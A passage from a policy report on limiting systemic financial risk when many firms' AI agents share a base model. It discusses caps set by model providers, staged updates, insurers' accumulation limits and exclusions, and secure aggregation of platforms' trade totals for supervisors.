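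DORA's register could still become the basis for a cap. At present, it may have similar entries for a bank that uses a model to draft letters and a bank that lets 10,000 agents trade with it. If each of the hundred firms also recorded the base model and the $20 million that its agents may sell, a supervisor could find the $2 billion total by adding up one column, before any crisis and without monitoring trades.

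### Limits set by model providers

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers. Limits at those three companies would therefore reach most agents, including those in industries that no financial regulator supervises.

A provider can already limit how many requests each customer makes. A cap across firms would limit the combined number of requests of one type from all customers, such as calls to tools that make payments. Suppose a provider's customers normally make a total of 2,000 of these calls a minute, and the provider slows them down above 5,000. If a false message led agents at many companies to pay at once, the provider could notice the jump within a minute, while each company would see only its own part of it.

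A count of requests measures exposure poorly because it leaves out the amount at stake in each one. Customers could report that amount with each request, but the provider would have to trust their figures.

An exchange is usually better placed than a model provider to cap trades, because it has the price and size of every order and can already stop trading. A provider's cap would be more useful for actions that never pass through an exchange, such as payments and code changes.

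#### Staged updates across firms

A provider can also limit the harm from its own updates by releasing them to a few companies first. Suppose a hundred companies run payment agents on one model, and each company has a $500,000 cap on unverified payments. If an update makes the model misread invoices and every company receives it on the same day, together they could make $50 million of unverified payments before the caps stopped them. If five companies receive it a month before the others, and the error is caught in that month, the total could reach only $2.5 million.

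Those five companies take a risk that benefits the other ninety-five, so the provider might have to pay them or rotate which customers take it. The provider would also need to learn of their errors quickly, because a company that quietly corrects its overpayments gives the others no warning.

Customers can avoid a sudden update by staying on a fixed version, but only until the provider retires it. If the provider retires a version for everyone on one date, many companies will switch during the final week, whatever their own plans for testing. The provider could prevent this by giving groups of customers different retirement dates.

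#### Objections to caps by providers

Confidentiality is one obstacle. An investment firm doesn't want its model provider to know what it is about to sell, and their contract may bar the provider from reading the firm's requests. The provider could count requests by type without reading their content, but this would make it even harder to tell large payments from small ones.

Competition law is another obstacle. It normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a common cap agreed by the leading providers would do that. A provider that acts alone avoids this problem, but customers it slows down can move to a rival, and a dominant provider may face complaints that it treats some customers unfairly. A cap that a public authority designed and required would carry much less legal risk.

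The hardest objection is that a model provider would gain private control over markets. In the bond example, a provider that slowed some firms' agents and not others' would in effect decide who sold at $99 and who sold at $90. It might favour its largest customers or protect its own investments. Slowing every customer's agents in the same proportion would help, but the provider would still choose when to do it.

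Stock exchanges, like model providers, are often private companies, and they halt trading. US exchanges need the SEC's approval for their trading rules, which they publish in advance. The same arrangement could work for model providers. A regulator would approve the trigger and the size of the slowdown, and the provider would apply them and publish a record afterwards. Without such oversight, a provider should restrict itself to staged updates and stopping models it knows are faulty, because these decisions concern its own product rather than its customers' business.

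### Insurers' accumulation limits

Insurers have long dealt with single events that affect many customers. Suppose an insurer charges each of 400 companies $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover against errors by their agents. In a typical year, 1% of the companies claim the full amount, so the insurer collects $8 million and pays out $4 million. But 300 of the companies run their agents on the same base model. If a bad update causes a full loss at 60% of them, the insurer has to pay 180 claims totaling $180 million, more than 22 years of premiums.

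This build-up of exposure to one cause is called accumulation. The insurer can limit it by selling less coverage. If the insurer can bear a loss of $50 million from one model and each claim would be $1 million, it can insure 83 of the model's users if it assumes that 60% would claim, but only 50 if it assumes that all would.

The insurer could instead keep all 300 customers and cap its total payout for one model's failure at $50 million. Each of the 180 claimants would then receive about 28 cents on the dollar. Either option protects the insurer, but a payout cap leaves customers least protected when the shared model fails, which is the event a fleet limit is meant to cover. A company that counts on its insurance when it sets its fleet limit should check whether its policy has such a cap.

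Many AI losses do not accumulate in this way. Wrong advice from one company's chatbot, for example, seldom causes claims at other companies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which examines 55 AI threats, concludes that heavy reliance on a few base models is the clearest example of a new problem for insurers.

#### Policies that do not mention AI

An insurer can apply an accumulation limit only if it knows which policies would pay. Most of the risk from AI agents is in ordinary policies for cyberattacks, professional errors and general liability, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. These policies don't clearly cover or exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. The same model failure might lead to a claim for a professional error at one company and for a cyber incident at another. Unless the insurer's professional liability and cyber departments compare their policies,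 the insurer will not notice that both companies depend on the same model.

NotPetya, a malicious program that spread through many companies' computers in 2017, led to claims under policies that insurers had written without considering such an attack. Lloyd's then required property reinsurance contracts to state by 2020 whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that regulators and Lloyd's set a similar deadline for AI. It also recommends that insurers track their AI exposure across all their policies, and that Lloyd's do so across its whole market.

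#### Exclusions

Some insurers are dealing with the uncertainty by withdrawing cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, has issued clauses that exclude losses arising from generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* observes that such clauses make policies clearer only by removing protection. The paper relies on insurers' public statements, so it can't establish what they would pay in a particular case.

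*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a narrower exclusion, at least for now. Insurers would cover a company's own errors with its agents but exclude losses that start with a failure at the model provider. In the example above, a company that gave its agents the wrong instructions could still claim, but none of the 180 companies hit by the bad update could. The exclusion would keep the insurer solvent, but the companies would bear the whole loss from a shared fault, so each would have to base its fleet limit on its own capital.

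The insurer's share of the loss also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose the insurer has bought reinsurance that pays for losses above $20 million from a single event. If the 180 claims count as one event, the insurer pays $20 million and the reinsurer pays $160 million. If each claim counts separately, none exceeds $20 million, so the insurer pays the full $180 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore advises insurers to consider specifying in the contract what links several losses into one event. For agents, the contract could name a common base model, a common update or both.

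#### What insurers can require

An insurer can refuse cover or charge more for it, but it can't stop an agent's payment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers require tests of the agents and work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI. An insurer could also require a fleet limit, much as some require sprinklers in a warehouse. Since a policy usually lasts a year, it should also require customers to report a change of model. Otherwise a hundred customers could move to the same model, and the insurer would not find out until they renewed.

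*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes three ways to cover failures too large for private insurers to pay for: a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs) and government guarantees. It also warns that insurers might suddenly withdraw cover after a disaster. Their withdrawal of terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. The paper's corresponding author works for a company that insures AI agents, so the paper's forecast that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 deserves some caution. Its advice to count exposure by model provider does not depend on that forecast.

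### Totalling trades without revealing clients

Regulators, providers and insurers all lack the total. In the bond example, each firm knows its own sales but nobody can add them up in time, because the firms won't show their clients' trades to one another. Kohli proposes a way for investment platforms to calculate such totals privately. He has tested it only in simulations. Each day it would work as follows:

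1. Each platform divides every client's net trade by the usual size of that client's trades, and cuts off extreme values so that no single client can dominate.
2. It adds up the results for all its clients.
3. The platforms combine their sums by secure aggregation, a technique that reveals the total but not the parts.
4. The supervisor receives the total with some random noise added, which hides whether any one client traded.

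The platforms would send a second total, in dollars, the same way. The supervisor could use it to trigger the participation breaker that Kohli tested in his market simulations.

Secure aggregation can hide the figures that make up a total. Suppose platform A's clients sell $30 million of shares, B's sell $50 million and C's buy $20 million, so the total is −$60 million. Beforehand, each pair of platforms secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own.

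| | True figure | Random numbers | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | −30 | +700 and +200 | 870 |
| Platform B | −50 | −700 and +400 | −350 |
| Platform C | +20 | −200 and −400 | −580 |
| Total | −60 | 0 | −60 |

The reported figures reveal nothing about each platform's trades, but the random numbers cancel in the total.

#### How a total reveals correlation

The supervisor can calculate the effective number of agents from these totals alone. Let N be the number of clients, each with one agent, and S the day's total of their scaled trades. After scaling, each trade has an average of zero and a variance of 1. If the trades are unrelated, purchases and sales mostly cancel, and S² averages only N. If all the clients always make the same trade, S is N times that trade, and S² averages N². For an average correlation of r between two clients' trades,

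Average of S² = N + N(N − 1)r

Dividing N² by the average of S², which is N(1 + (N − 1)r), gives the effective number of independent investors, N/(1 + (N − 1)r). With 100,000 clients and a correlation of 0.5, N² is 10 billion and S² averages about 5 billion, so the clients trade like about two independent investors.

The noise makes S² larger on average, but the supervisor knows the noise's variance and can subtract it. The noise only has to hide one client, so it does not need to grow with the number of clients. The part of S² that comes from correlated trades grows with N², so the noise hardly matters in a large group. At the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the median error in the effective number was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with 10 million.

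Noisy totals are harder to use for the breaker than for the effective number, because the вreaker has to respond to a single day's figure, while the effective number is an average over 1,260 trading days. With 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, noise added 23 percentage points to the share of days on which the breaker restricted trading. The breaker then reduced the worst agent-driven falls by 24%, compared with 41% when it used exact figures. With a million clients, it worked about as well as with exact figures.

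#### What the method would miss

A total for the whole market does not show crowding in a single security, because purchases of one stock offset sales of another. When Kohli made the simulated agents act more strongly on their opinions, the largest five-day moves they caused in individual stocks, measured relative to the index, grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, but the falls they caused in the index hardly changed. Platforms could calculate a total for each stock in the same way, but each additional total reveals a little more about clients, so the supervisor would need more noise to protect them equally well.

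The total also does not identify the base model, so a supervisor who saw many clients selling together could not tell whether their agents shared a model, a risk rule or just a good reason to sell. Separate totals for each base model would come closer to a fleet limit across firms, but every platform would have to know which model its agents run on, including agents it buys from vendors.

A daily total would also arrive too late for the fastest failures. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and the Flash Crash of 2010 took place within one afternoon. Platforms could report every minute, but more frequent reports would again reveal more about clients. For sudden failures, firms would still have to rely mainly on their own ledgers and the exchanges' trading halts.

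Secrecy also makes false reports harder to catch. Nobody sees a platform's own figure, so a platform that leaves out some clients, through error or to avoid the breaker, may go unnoticed. Supervisors would need the power to audit platforms afterwards. Kohli assumes that everyone runs the system correctly, and his analysis mostly doesn't cover platforms that collude with whoever operates it. In the example with three platforms, A and B could add up their figures and subtract them from the total to learn C's. The noise would not prevent this, because it is only large enough to hide one client, which is far too little to hide a whole platform.

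Finally, the totals cover only past trades, which may not reveal a fault that the agents share. Supervisors would therefore also need joint drills, in which many firms give their agents the same false story in a test environment and privately report how much the agents try to sell.
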